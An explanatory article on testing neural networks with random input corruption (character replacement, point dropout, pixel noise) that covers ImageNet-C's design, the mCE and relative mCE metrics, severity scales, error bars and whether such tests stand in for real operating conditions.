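# Random input corruption as a reliability test for neural networks: character replacement, point dropout and pixel noise

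## Three ways of damaging an input at random

Random input corruption is a way to test a trained machine-learning model. The tester takes inputs with known correct answers, damages them at random, and records how often the model still answers correctly. The damage can be replaced characters in text, missing points in a 3D scan, or noise added to the pixels of an image. Most models tested this way are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights. A training procedure adjusts these weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules a network follows, so engineers learn how reliable it is mainly by testing it.

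A corruption here is a change that the tester makes to a test input without reference to the model, and that should not change the correct answer. Its severity is the setting that controls the amount of damage, such as the share of characters replaced.

### What held-out accuracy leaves open

The usual score for a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of several categories, comes from held-out data. Developers collect examples from some source, set a portion aside before training, and later count how many of those the model labels correctly. On undamaged inputs this share is the clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write it as

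$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y),$$

the probability that the model $f$ returns the correct label $y$ for an input $x$, when the pair comes from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that also supplied the training data. With enough examples the estimate is precise: a score of 90% on 10,000 held-out images has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

That precision holds only for inputs from $\mathcal{D}$. Once a model is in use, its inputs may come from a cheaper camera or from people typing in a hurry. Such a difference between the training inputs and later inputs is called a distribution shift. The held-out score cannot reflect it, because the held-out examples share the peculiarities of the training examples. Suppose that in a set of photographs, both an animal's outline and the fine texture of its coat identify the species. A network that relies on texture and one that relies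 on outline can then get the same held-out score and differ in accuracy only when something, such as grain from a poor sensor, wipes out the texture.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that 
correlations that matter for the task may be indistinguishable in the training data from accidents of data collection, so performance inside the training distribution need not predict performance outside it. In a related experiment, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) runs stress tests on deep networks with nearly equal held-out accuracy and finds systematic differences between them.

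Accuracy can fall sharply when inputs are damaged, and scores on undamaged inputs may not show which network will lose more. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) compared networks that recognise objects from point clouds, which are sets of 3D coordinates. PointNet, an early design, labelled 90.7% of undamaged test objects correctly, and SimpleView, a later one, labelled 93.9%. After random deletion of points, PointNet's accuracy averaged 87.6% over five severities, and SimpleView's averaged 69.2%.

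A corruption test creates an artificial shift in the data by using a program to damage an existing test set. The program can vary one kind of damage at a time, and the original labels still apply. Real data from elsewhere differ in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy is hard to trace to a cause. Ren and colleagues point out that real scans mix scanner noise with hidden surfaces, and that real chairs may differ in style from the computer-designed chairs in the training set. The drawbacks of a corruption test are that its shift is artificial and that steadiness under one kind of damage is weak evidence of steadiness under another. PointNet's accuracy was steady when points went missing but fell to 12.1% when the program added between 10 and 50 stray points.

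### The three operations

**Pixel noise.** Treat a greyscale image as a grid of brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). For each pixel $x_i$ the program draws a random number $\epsilon_i$, independently of all the other pixels, adds it, and clips the result to the valid range:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \min(1, \max(0,\; x_i + \epsilon_i)).$$

The draw is usually either Gaussian, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, or uniform, with every value between $-w$ and $w$ equally likely. Uniform noise has variance

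$$\int_{-w}^{w} \frac{u^2}{2w}\,du = \frac{w^2}{3},$$

so its standard deviation is $w/\sqrt{3}$, and uniform noise with $w = 0.35$ is about as strong as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.2$. For a small example, take three pixels at 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 and draws of +0.05, −0.12 and +0.14. The sums are 0.25, 0.38 and 1.04, and clipping brings the last one down to 1.

When noise pushes pixels out of range, clipping makes the formula $w^2/3$ overstate the noise that reaches the network. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, reduced their images to 30% contrast, which puts every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65, and then added uniform noise. Nothing needed clipping up to $w = 0.35$, but the program clipped 17.2% of pixels to pure black or pure white at $w = 0.6$ and 44.4% at $w = 0.9$.

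**Character replacement** changes each character, independently and with probability $p$, to one drawn uniformly from the digits, upper- and lower-case letters and common punctuation (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *How Perturbations Propagate*). "The train leaves at nine" has 24 characters, including spaces, so $p = 0.1$ gives 2.4 replacements on average. One possible result is "The trKin leaves a; nine".

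Character replacement at rate $p$ leaves a word of $n$ letters unchanged with probability $(1-p)^n$, ignoring the rare draws that return the original letter. Even at $p = 0.1$, it damages about 41% of five-letter words and 65% of ten-letter words.

Other studies measure severity in other units. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) fixes the share of words to damage, from 5% to 30%, and its two kinds of spelling error change one character in each of those words. A per-character rule would need $p$ of about 0.02 to damage only one five-letter word in ten. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) adds, deletes and replaces characters, each with a 10% probability. If those chances apply to every character independently, only about a fifth of five-letter words stay intact. In *perturber*, a paper on a software library of text edits, Tran (2026) warns that "typos" may mean different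 edits in different studies. Readers comparing results on noisy text therefore need to check which unit each study uses.

**Point dropout** deletes a random share of the points in a point cloud. Ren and colleagues start with 1,024 points per object, shuffle them, and delete the last part of the list. Across their five severity levels, the deleted share ranges from 0.25, which leaves 768 points, to 0.75, which leaves 256. *Point Cloud Augmentation with Weighted Local Transformations* (2021) includes a similar test, called "Dropout", at rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. This differs from the better-known dropout technique, which switches off random units inside a network during training. If each point is deleted with a fixed probability instead, the number of points left varies. At a probability of 75%, it averages 256, with a standard deviation of about 14.

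Deleting four of a cube's eight corners at random leaves one of 70 possible sets of corners. Six of those sets form a single face, so the cube becomes a flat square in about 9% of runs. With 1,024 points, random deletion mostly thins a shape out and rarely removes a whole region, whereas an obstacle in front of a scanner would remove one. At the highest severity, a part made of 20 points disappears completely about 0.3% of the time, but a part made of five points, perhaps the cord of a lamp, disappears about 24% of the time.

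### Whether the correct answer survives

In all three operations, the tester keeps the label from the undamaged input, assuming it still fits the damaged one. At high enough severity, this assumption fails in one of two ways. The damage can turn the input into a valid example of something else, so a model that reads the damaged input correctly is marked wrong. Or it can destroy the information the task depends on, so neither a person nor a model can do better than guess.

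Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) observe in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* that a single pixel seldom matters much to an image task, while a single character can change the class of a text. For example, one replacement can turn "Meet at 4" into "Meet at 7", or "Dan" into "Jan". Uniform replacement affects digits as well as letters, and at $p = 0.1$ a four-digit number has at least one digit replaced 34% of the time. Most of these replacements put a letter or punctuation mark where the digit was, so the error is visible. But up to about 15% put in a different digit, and nothing in the text then shows that it was changed.

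A benchmark can guard against this. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a test from French text with missing apostrophes, missing accents and keyboard slips, and left all numerical values unchanged. They excluded slips that spell another common word and listed collisions such as *d'eux* ("of them"), which becomes *deux* ("two") without its apostrophe. Two language models then screened all 4,200 question sets, each with an original and two damaged versions. Three human reviewers checked the 26 sets with failed or invalid assessments from one of the models and a random sample of 210 others, and the team replaced four sets.

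So the assumption can very nearly hold, at least when no more than about a tenth of the words are damaged, as was the case there. But people do mistype numbers, and a test that leaves every number intact misses some of the most harmful errors in real use.

The assumption that meaning survives is much less safe at higher severities. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) treats its strongest typing noise as a stress test because the edits may affect whether anyone can recover the information the task requires. Tran used a language model to judge whether meaning survived. It found the same meaning in all the pairs where only the layout had changed, but in only 74% of those with word-level edits, which include typos, dropped words and swapped words. These figures come from six source texts, so they illustrate the problem but give only a rough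 estimate of its size.

Noise can also make an image's label wrong. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows a handwritten 5 whose gaps fill with noise until it looks like an 8, and a 4 whose open top closes into the loop of a 9. In a small colour photograph, Gaussian noise makes a bird increasingly resemble a frog among plants. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so it has a tiny probability of turning any image into any other. For this reason, *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) notes that the assumption that labels stay the same is certain to fail for Gaussian perturbations. That probability is negligible at ordinary settings, and the practical concern is the top of the severity range. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruptions in ImageNet-C, their benchmark of damaged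 photographs, as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

The best way to check whether a damaged input still fits its label is to show it to people. In a laboratory study, Geirhos and colleagues found that people recognised objects under uniform noise far better than three well-known networks did. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) extends the comparison over the full, continuous range of visible damage and reports a larger gap between people and networks than earlier work had detected, especially for blur. If people succeed where a network fails, the label still applies and the error is the network's, but a low score is hard to interpret when people fail too.

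### Average case and worst case

Random damage measures how a model does on the average draw. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

Here $C$ is a set of corruption functions, $c$ is one of them, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the accuracy over them according to how often each occurs. The weights should approximate real-world frequencies, which testers seldom know. Against this they set a common formulation of adversarial robustness. Write

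$$A(\delta)=\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

for the model's accuracy once a change $\delta$ has been added to its inputs. Adversarial robustness is the lowest value that this accuracy can take:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} A(\delta).$$

The change $\delta$ is now the one of size at most $b$ that does the most harm to this particular model. (Here $p$ denotes the way size is measured, not the replacement probability.) As written, the formula uses a single change for all inputs. Attackers usually choose a separate change for each input, which moves the minimum inside the probability and can lower the score but not raise it.

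The average-case and worst-case scores can differ greatly. If a network misclassifies an image on one noise draw in a thousand, that image contributes 0.999 to the average-case score. If that draw is within the attacker's limit, the image contributes 0 to a worst-case score in which the corruption is chosen separately for each input.

Chan and colleagues compared chosen and random damage in language models, which read text as tokens, often pieces of words. They picked token positions at random, used the model's gradients (which indicate how each change would raise its error) to shortlist 50 replacements for each, and kept the most damaging one. In all six models tested, these tokens disrupted the output more than random tokens at the same positions. Even a partial search helps an attacker. Desai and colleagues corrupted the words that mattered most to a classifier's prediction, and in most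 cases accuracy fell further than when they corrupted words picked at random. A good score on random damage therefore gives no assurance against someone looking for failures. It is also unsafe to infer performance on random damage from adversarial attacks. Ren and colleagues left such attacks out of their benchmark because worst-case performance does not reflect how a classifier copes with the damage that ordinary scanning causes.

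### Noise in the test and noise in training

Developers also add noise to training examples to make a network less sensitive to it. The code can be the same as in a corruption test, but only training changes the network. Testing a network only on the kind of noise it was trained on can make it seem more robust than it is. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images with uniform noise, and it outscored human observers on such images. But it scored close to chance on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white and looks much the same to a person.

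Benchmark designers restrict what a network may train on. Ren and colleagues forbid training on operations similar to those in their test. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on their test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They permit other distortions, including uniform noise, even though Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions in their test. How different the training noise must be from the test noise is a matter of judgement. Two scores on the same benchmark are comparable only if both reports state what the networks trained on.

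## How a corruption test is run and scored

To run a corruption test, the tester freezes a trained model, measures its accuracy on the undamaged test set, and chooses the types and severities of damage. The tester then makes a damaged copy of the test set for each combination, scores the model on every copy, and condenses the results into one or a few numbers. Choices at several of these steps can change which of two models scores better. ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of damaged photographs, is a useful example of the whole procedure because later benchmarks have borrowed much of its design.

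### From a frozen model to damaged copies

Freezing a model means fixing its weights and every step that processes an input before it reaches the network. For images, the main such step is resizing. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, tested networks on two released versions of ImageNet-C that differ in image size. EfficientNet-L2, a large image classifier, had a mean corruption error (defined below; lower is better) of 47.5 on images 224 pixels wide and 42.5 on images 299 pixels wide. Models that answer written questions about images also need fixed question wording and answer format. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 such models and corrupted only the images.

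The tester then measures clean accuracy on the same items the program will later corrupt, because a fall in accuracy might otherwise come from a harder set of items. ImageNet-C uses the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories.

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
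- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type has five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the damage also varies within a severity. For example, every image gets its own fog cloud.

Developers may not train on these 15 types, but they need damaged images to compare training settings when making a network more robust. Using the test images for this would inflate their final scores, so the benchmark includes four extra types, one per group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and changes in colour saturation. The extra types are not fully separate from the test types, because speckle noise is Gaussian noise scaled by the brightness of each pixel. Settings that do well on it will probably do well on the test's noise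 types too.

### What the severity levels mean

A severity level is only a label for a setting in the code. YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, includes an adaptation of the ImageNet-C authors' code, from which these settings come:

| Type of damage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Shot noise: average count at full brightness | 60 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
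| Impulse noise: share of values replaced | 3% | 6% | 9% | 17% | 27% |
| Contrast: share kept | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaussian noise on images of 32 pixels or less | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The standard deviation of the Gaussian noise applies to brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and it grows by a factor of about 1.5 with each severity level. At severity 5, clipping turns about 19% of mid-grey values pure black or pure white.

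Shot noise imitates the grain in images from a sensor that counts photons. The program replaces a brightness $x$ with $k/c$, where $k$ is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean $cx$ and $c$ is the setting in the table. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the new brightness has variance $cx/c^2 = x/c$, and dark areas receive much less noise than bright ones. For a mid-grey value of 0.5, the standard deviation rises from 0.09 at severity 1 to 0.41 at severity 5, close to the Gaussian settings.

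The same severity level can mean different amounts of corruption in different editions of a benchmark. On 32×32-pixel images, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10, which is between the values for severities 1 and 2 on full-size photographs.

Severity levels are also not comparable between corruption types. Averaged over nine models, Saxena and colleagues found that glass blur at its lowest severity reduced accuracy by 8.1 percentage points, while darkening at its highest severity reduced it by 1.6. Converting all corruptions to a common scale could help. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) describes a measure of how different two images look, and uses it to find the strength of Gaussian noise that matches each ImageNet-C corruption. This makes the visible damage comparable, but two corruptions that look equally strong may still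 reduce a network's accuracy by different amounts.

### Files or fresh noise

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their damaged photographs as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has faint traces of compression. People can hardly see the difference, but it can greatly affect a network's accuracy. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on images with Gaussian noise and then tested it on Gaussian noise at severity 5 (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019). It labelled 57% of images correctly when the program added the noise in memory without compressing the images, but only 10% when it used the released files.

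The storage format also changes how useful noise training appears to be. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, noise training raised Inception v3's accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% when the images were corrupted in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% when they were read from saved files.

The benchmark's instructions, in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend the released files because they make the evaluation deterministic and consistent. This suits a leaderboard, but the released files are compressed, so the "Gaussian noise" score measures resistance to noise followed by compression. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats in-memory and on-disk corruptions as separate tests, which seems safest when both are available.

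### Corruption error and mCE

Some types of damage are much harder than others. AlexNet, an early deep network that serves as the benchmark's baseline, has an average error of 56.5% over the five brightness settings and 92.3% under impulse noise. To make the types more comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same damaged images. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

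$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this over the 15 types:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f.$$

Papers usually give both as percentages. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition, and a model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet on every corruption type has an mCE of 50.

A model can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all images, damaged or not. The relative version removes the clean error first, and so measures how much the error rises:

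$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

Relative mCE is the average of these values over the 15 types.

Suppose a model has a clean error of 20% and errors of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% at the five severities of one type of damage. The baseline has a clean error of 45% and errors of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The damaged errors sum to 250 for the model and 350 for the baseline, so the corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, and the model seems clearly more robust. For the relative score, the tester subtracts five times the clean error from each sum, which leaves 250 − 100 = 150 for the model and 350 − 225 = 125 for the baseline. The relative corruption error is 150/125, or 120%, so the model is less robust by this score.

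The model is a better choice than the baseline for a noisy camera because it makes fewer errors at every severity. The relative score is more useful to someone who knows only the clean errors and wants to know how much they understate the errors under noise. On average, the model's error rises by 30 points and the baseline's by 25.

The relative score favours models with little accuracy to lose. In the example, the baseline can lose at most 55 points, while the model can lose 80. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 categories is wrong 99.9% of the time on both clean and damaged images, so its relative score is a perfect 0. A relative score is therefore hard to interpret without the clean error beside it.

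Real networks show the same conflict: ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0.

Hendrycks and Dietterich print the formula for the relative score without the inner brackets. Taken literally, it subtracts the clean error only once, which would change the example's score from 120% to 230/305, or 75%, and reverse the conclusion. Their published results fit only the bracketed version. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's average error is 80% of AlexNet's 88.6%, or 70.9%. Subtracting each network's clean error (23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet) gives 47.0/45.1, or 104%, which is the published value.

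### Counting changed answers

ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark from the same paper, measures whether a model's answer stays the same under very small changes, whatever that answer is. Each test photograph becomes a short sequence of more than 30 frames. In one sequence the image slides sideways by one pixel per frame, and in others it rotates, brightens or gathers snow. There are ten such perturbations, and the rules on training are the same as for ImageNet-C. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames for a perturbation $p$, the flip probability is

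$$\text{flip probability}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{d_i}{n-1},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of times the model's label changes from one frame to the next in sequence $i$. Noise sequences need a different comparison. Their frames are separate noisy copies of one clean image and have no natural order, so $d_i$ is then the number of noisy frames whose label differs from that of the clean first frame.

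Suppose a model labels six frames cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat. In a sliding sequence, the label changes in two of the five steps between frames, so the flip probability is 40%. In a noise sequence, one of the five noisy frames gets a different label from the clean first frame, so the flip probability is 20%.

A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average over the ten perturbations. The top-5 distance measures how much a model's five most likely labels change rank.

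A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that gives every frame the same label never flips. Models can also rank differently on mean corruption error (mCE) and flip rate. The image classifier ResNet-18 has a better mCE than VGG-19 (84.7 against 88.9) but a worse mean flip rate (72.8 against 66.9).

### Choices that change a ranking

Any baseline gives a usable score, and Hendrycks and Dietterich write that even one that is always wrong will do. But different baselines can rank models differently, because dividing by the baseline's errors determines how much each corruption type counts. With AlexNet as the baseline, one percentage point of error under brightness changes counts 1.6 times as much as one point under impulse noise. Suppose model A has 40% error under brightness changes and 80% under impulse noise, and model B has 45% and 74%. The plain averages are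 60% for A and 59.5% for B, so B is slightly ahead. After division by AlexNet's errors, the averages are 78.7% for A and 79.9% for B, so A is ahead.

The relative score is even more sensitive because it divides by the increase in AlexNet's error, which can be small. AlexNet's error rises by only about 17 points under JPEG compression, so SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative corruption error of 229% on that type. This raises SqueezeNet's relative mCE from about 110 to 118.

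Saxena and colleagues instead use the model's own accuracy on the question without the image as their reference point. They divide each drop in accuracy by the accuracy the model gains from having the image, so 100% means the corruption has cancelled the whole gain. This is easier to interpret than a comparison with AlexNet, but it also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam-style questions, one model gains only 7.1 points from the images and another gains 17.0, so a one-point drop counts as 14% for the first model and 6% for the second.

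**The severity range.** Consider two invented models with these errors:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 25% | 40% | 65% | 90% | 48% |
| Model B | 40% | 44% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 48% |

A and B have the same corruption error whichever baseline is used. If severity 5 is left out, A does much better, with an average error of 37.5% compared with 46% for B. If a level more severe than 5 were added, B would almost certainly do better than A.

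Some papers change the standard range of severity levels. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests a network design inspired by the Game of Life, adds four stronger levels of Gaussian noise, up to a standard deviation of 1.20. At that setting, about two thirds of mid-grey values become pure black or white. Differences between models at such levels may be real, but they are probably not relevant to any camera.

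The simplest protection against a misleading single score is to publish the whole degradation curve, meaning the error at every severity. If model A has lower error under mild noise and model B has lower error under heavy noise, readers can choose the one that suits the noise they expect. However, curves that cross don't give the single ranking that a leaderboard needs.

An average over 15 corruption types counts each as separate evidence, but several of them test nearly the same thing. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, trained otherwise identical networks, each with one corruption added to its training images. For each pair of corruptions, they scored how much of the benefit of training on one carried over to the other, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The three noise types overlapped strongly with one another, and noise, blur,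 pixelation and JPEG compression also overlapped considerably.

Overlap between corruption types affects comparisons between training methods. On the eight types that overlap most (the noises, the blurs and pixelation), a ResNet-50 trained with ANT had an average corruption error of 60, and one trained with AugMix had 66. On the other seven types, ANT had 68 and AugMix 65. ANT leads by about two points when all 15 types have equal weight, but AugMix would lead if the seven types had more than two thirds of the total weight.

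A benchmark's average score cannot show a weakness to a type of damage that the benchmark leaves out. Laugros and colleagues also devised two corruptions that did not overlap with anything in ImageNet-C. One paints over the edges of the image, and the other covers a random square. DeepAugment, which had the best overall result of the four training methods they compared, did worse on both corruptions than the other three methods and an ordinary ResNet-50.

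Saxena and colleagues tested each model under 133 combinations of corruption type and severity, and reported both the average drop and the largest single drop. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, Molmo2-8B had the largest single drop of nine models, at 33.9 points, but its average relative drop was the third lowest. Which measure matters more depends on whether the corruption that caused the large drop is likely to occur in use.

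A tester can also make several damaged copies of each item at one severity and count the item as correct only if the model gets every copy right. Two models with the same 90% average accuracy can score very differently on this stricter test. Suppose the first has an independent 90% chance of being right on each copy of any item, while the second is always right on 90% of items and always wrong on the rest. With five copies per item, the first model's score falls to $0.9^5$, or 59%, and the second's stays at 90%. The strict score thus reflects inconsistency between copies that average accuracy doesn't measure. It also depends on the number of copies (with ten, the first model would score 35%), so a report has to state that number. Even five or ten copies reveal very little about rare failures.

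### Sampling error and random seeds

A test set is a sample of the inputs that a tester could have used, so a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. For an accuracy $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 70% on 500 items has a standard error of 2 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about 66% to 74%. On the 50,000 images of ImageNet-C, the standard error would be 0.2 points.

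When two models take the same test, Miller recommends comparing them item by item. Items that both models get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference between their scores, so the standard error of that difference depends on how often the models disagree. For example, if one model gets 350 of 500 items right and the other gets 365, the difference is 3 points, and its standard error is 2.9 points if the scores are treated as two separate samples. If there are 20 items that only the second model gets right and 5 that only the first gets right, the paired standard error is 1.0 point, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If there are 55 and 40 such items instead, the paired standard error is 1.9 points and the result is inconclusive. The same method works for a single model's drop from clean to damaged inputs, because each damaged item has a clean version.

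Comparing many models pair by pair also raises the chance of a false positive. Nine models make 36 pairs, and even if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of several models differ on shared questions. With only two models, it amounts to the paired comparison.

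Picking out the worst of many results has a similar effect. If 133 measured drops had independent errors, each with a standard error of 1.5 points, the largest drop would average about 3.9 points even if no corruption did any harm. On the 532 MMMU-Pro questions that Saxena and colleagues used, two of the nine models had a worst drop of 5.6 points. Every drop is also measured from the same clean score, so an error in that score does not average out. Such an error may be why one model appeared to do about half a point better on damaged images than on clean ones.

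Ten damaged copies of each of 500 items give 5,000 answers, but not 5,000 independent observations, because an item that is hard in one copy is usually hard in the others. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the similarity of answers within each group. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

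His analysis of repeated answers to one question also shows how much extra copies can help. Suppose the model's chance of success on each item is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 500 items and one damaged copy of each, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Ten copies of each reduce it to 1.4, and no number of copies can bring it below 1.3. The same 5,000 answers from 5,000 different items would reduce it to 0.7. Where more labelled items are available, adding them is a better use of computing time than adding copies.

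Many language models choose their words partly by chance, which can add further randomness to the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, this randomness typically causes more than twice as much error as the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question therefore helps much more in that case than for a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input.

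Scores averaged over many types of corruption are usually more stable than scores for individual types. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) examines a benchmark that compares the mistakes of networks and people under various corruptions, and finds that the final scores are stable but the uncertainty within a single corruption is sometimes large. A claim that a model is weak against one type of corruption therefore needs an error bar for that type.

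A seed is the starting value for a program's random-number generator, and reusing it reproduces the same draws. Saxena and colleagues fix a seed for each item, so every model receives the same corrupted version and their results can be compared item by item. Fixing the seed makes a result repeatable, but to measure how much the result varies with different draws, the tester has to repeat the test with several seeds, as *SwordBench* does with five.

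The seed used in training can matter more than either the items or the noise draws. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which describes a method for making image classifiers more robust, reports results for eight training runs that differ only in their seed. Accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5% on clean images and from 34.2% to 37.6% on ImageNet-C, with standard deviations of about 0.14 points and 1.0 point. All eight runs beat the ordinary network's 32.9% on ImageNet-C, so the improvement is probably real, but its size ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 points. A one-point advantage on ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence if each network was trained only once.

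Scores for the same architecture also vary between laboratories. The leaderboard on the Ecosyste.ms page gives an ordinary ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7, but the baseline ResNet-50 used to test Patch Uniform, one of the listed training methods, scored 80.6. Patch Uniform lowered the mCE to 74.3, an improvement of 6.3 points over its own baseline and 2.4 over the leaderboard's.

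## The view that corruption tests stand in for real operating conditions

Most people who run a corruption test want to know how a model will perform in use. They treat the added damage as a substitute for the damage that cameras, scanners, weather and typists cause. On this view, a model that stays accurate under artificial noise will probably stay accurate with a noisy camera, and one that fails the test needs more work before release.

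### The case for the substitute

Inputs are often damaged in real use, and a test on clean inputs doesn't measure how a network handles that damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich name an everyday source for most of the corruption types in ImageNet-C. Low light produces Gaussian noise, bit errors can produce impulse noise, frost forms on lenses, and fast camera movement blurs the picture. Text and 3D data are damaged too. People hit the wrong keys when typing, and LiDAR scanners, which measure distances with laser pulses, lose points in fog and heavy rain.

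Speech recognition provides a precedent. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that researchers in that field pay more attention to street noise, background chatter and wind than to audio designed to fool a system, because these ordinary sounds are always present and still cause errors.

Field data are an alternative, but they are slow to collect and hard to interpret. If dense fog occurs in one hour out of 500, a thousand randomly chosen hours of driving will contain about two hours of it, and someone has to label the recordings. Foggy and clear recordings may also differ in traffic, headlights and season, whereas a program can change only the fog. It can also repeat the test exactly after every change to the model, and simulate conditions worse than any that have been recorded.

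Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each type of damage by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. Suppose that 70% of a camera's damaged images are noisy, 20% are blurred and 10% have snow in them, and that a model's accuracy on these is 80%, 60% and 40%. The weighted average is 72%, which is the share of correct answers the camera's owner can expect on damaged images over time. A worst-case score doesn't provide this figure, so the average is arguably more useful to an owner whom nobody is trying to attack.

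### How often each kind of damage occurs

The argument works only if the weights are about right. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as "frequently encountered in natural images", but they don't report how often each one occurs, and their benchmark weights all 15 types equally. In the example above, equal weights would change the result from 72% to 60%.

No single set of weights for the corruption types could suit every use, because images from a phone used indoors and a camera on a mountain road are corrupted in different ways. Realistic weights would also reflect how often images are undamaged, but mCE leaves those images out.

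In the published results, ResNet-18 has a better mCE than VGG-19 and does better on 13 of the 15 corruption types, all except fog and brightness. But VGG-19 has the lower clean error, 27.6% against 30.2%. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error rate recovers the plain error rates, which average about 70% for VGG-19 and 67% for ResNet-18 on damaged images. VGG-19 makes fewer errors overall unless more than about 44% of the images are damaged. If 10% are damaged, its total error is 31.9%, and ResNet-18's is 33.9%. A buyer who chose by mCE would probably get the less accurate network for most cameras.

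But the weights don't always affect the ranking. ResNet-50 has lower error than both of these networks on clean images and on every corruption type, so no reweighting of the types could put either of them ahead, though reweighting the severities within a type might. A tester who doesn't know the real frequencies can try several plausible sets of weights and see whether the ranking changes. This requires the score for each type, which is a good reason to publish those scores along with the average.

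### What ImageNet-C showed in 2019

When Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the benchmark, they used it to ask whether several years of progress on clean photographs had also made networks more robust. These are some of their results, with lower numbers better in every column:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
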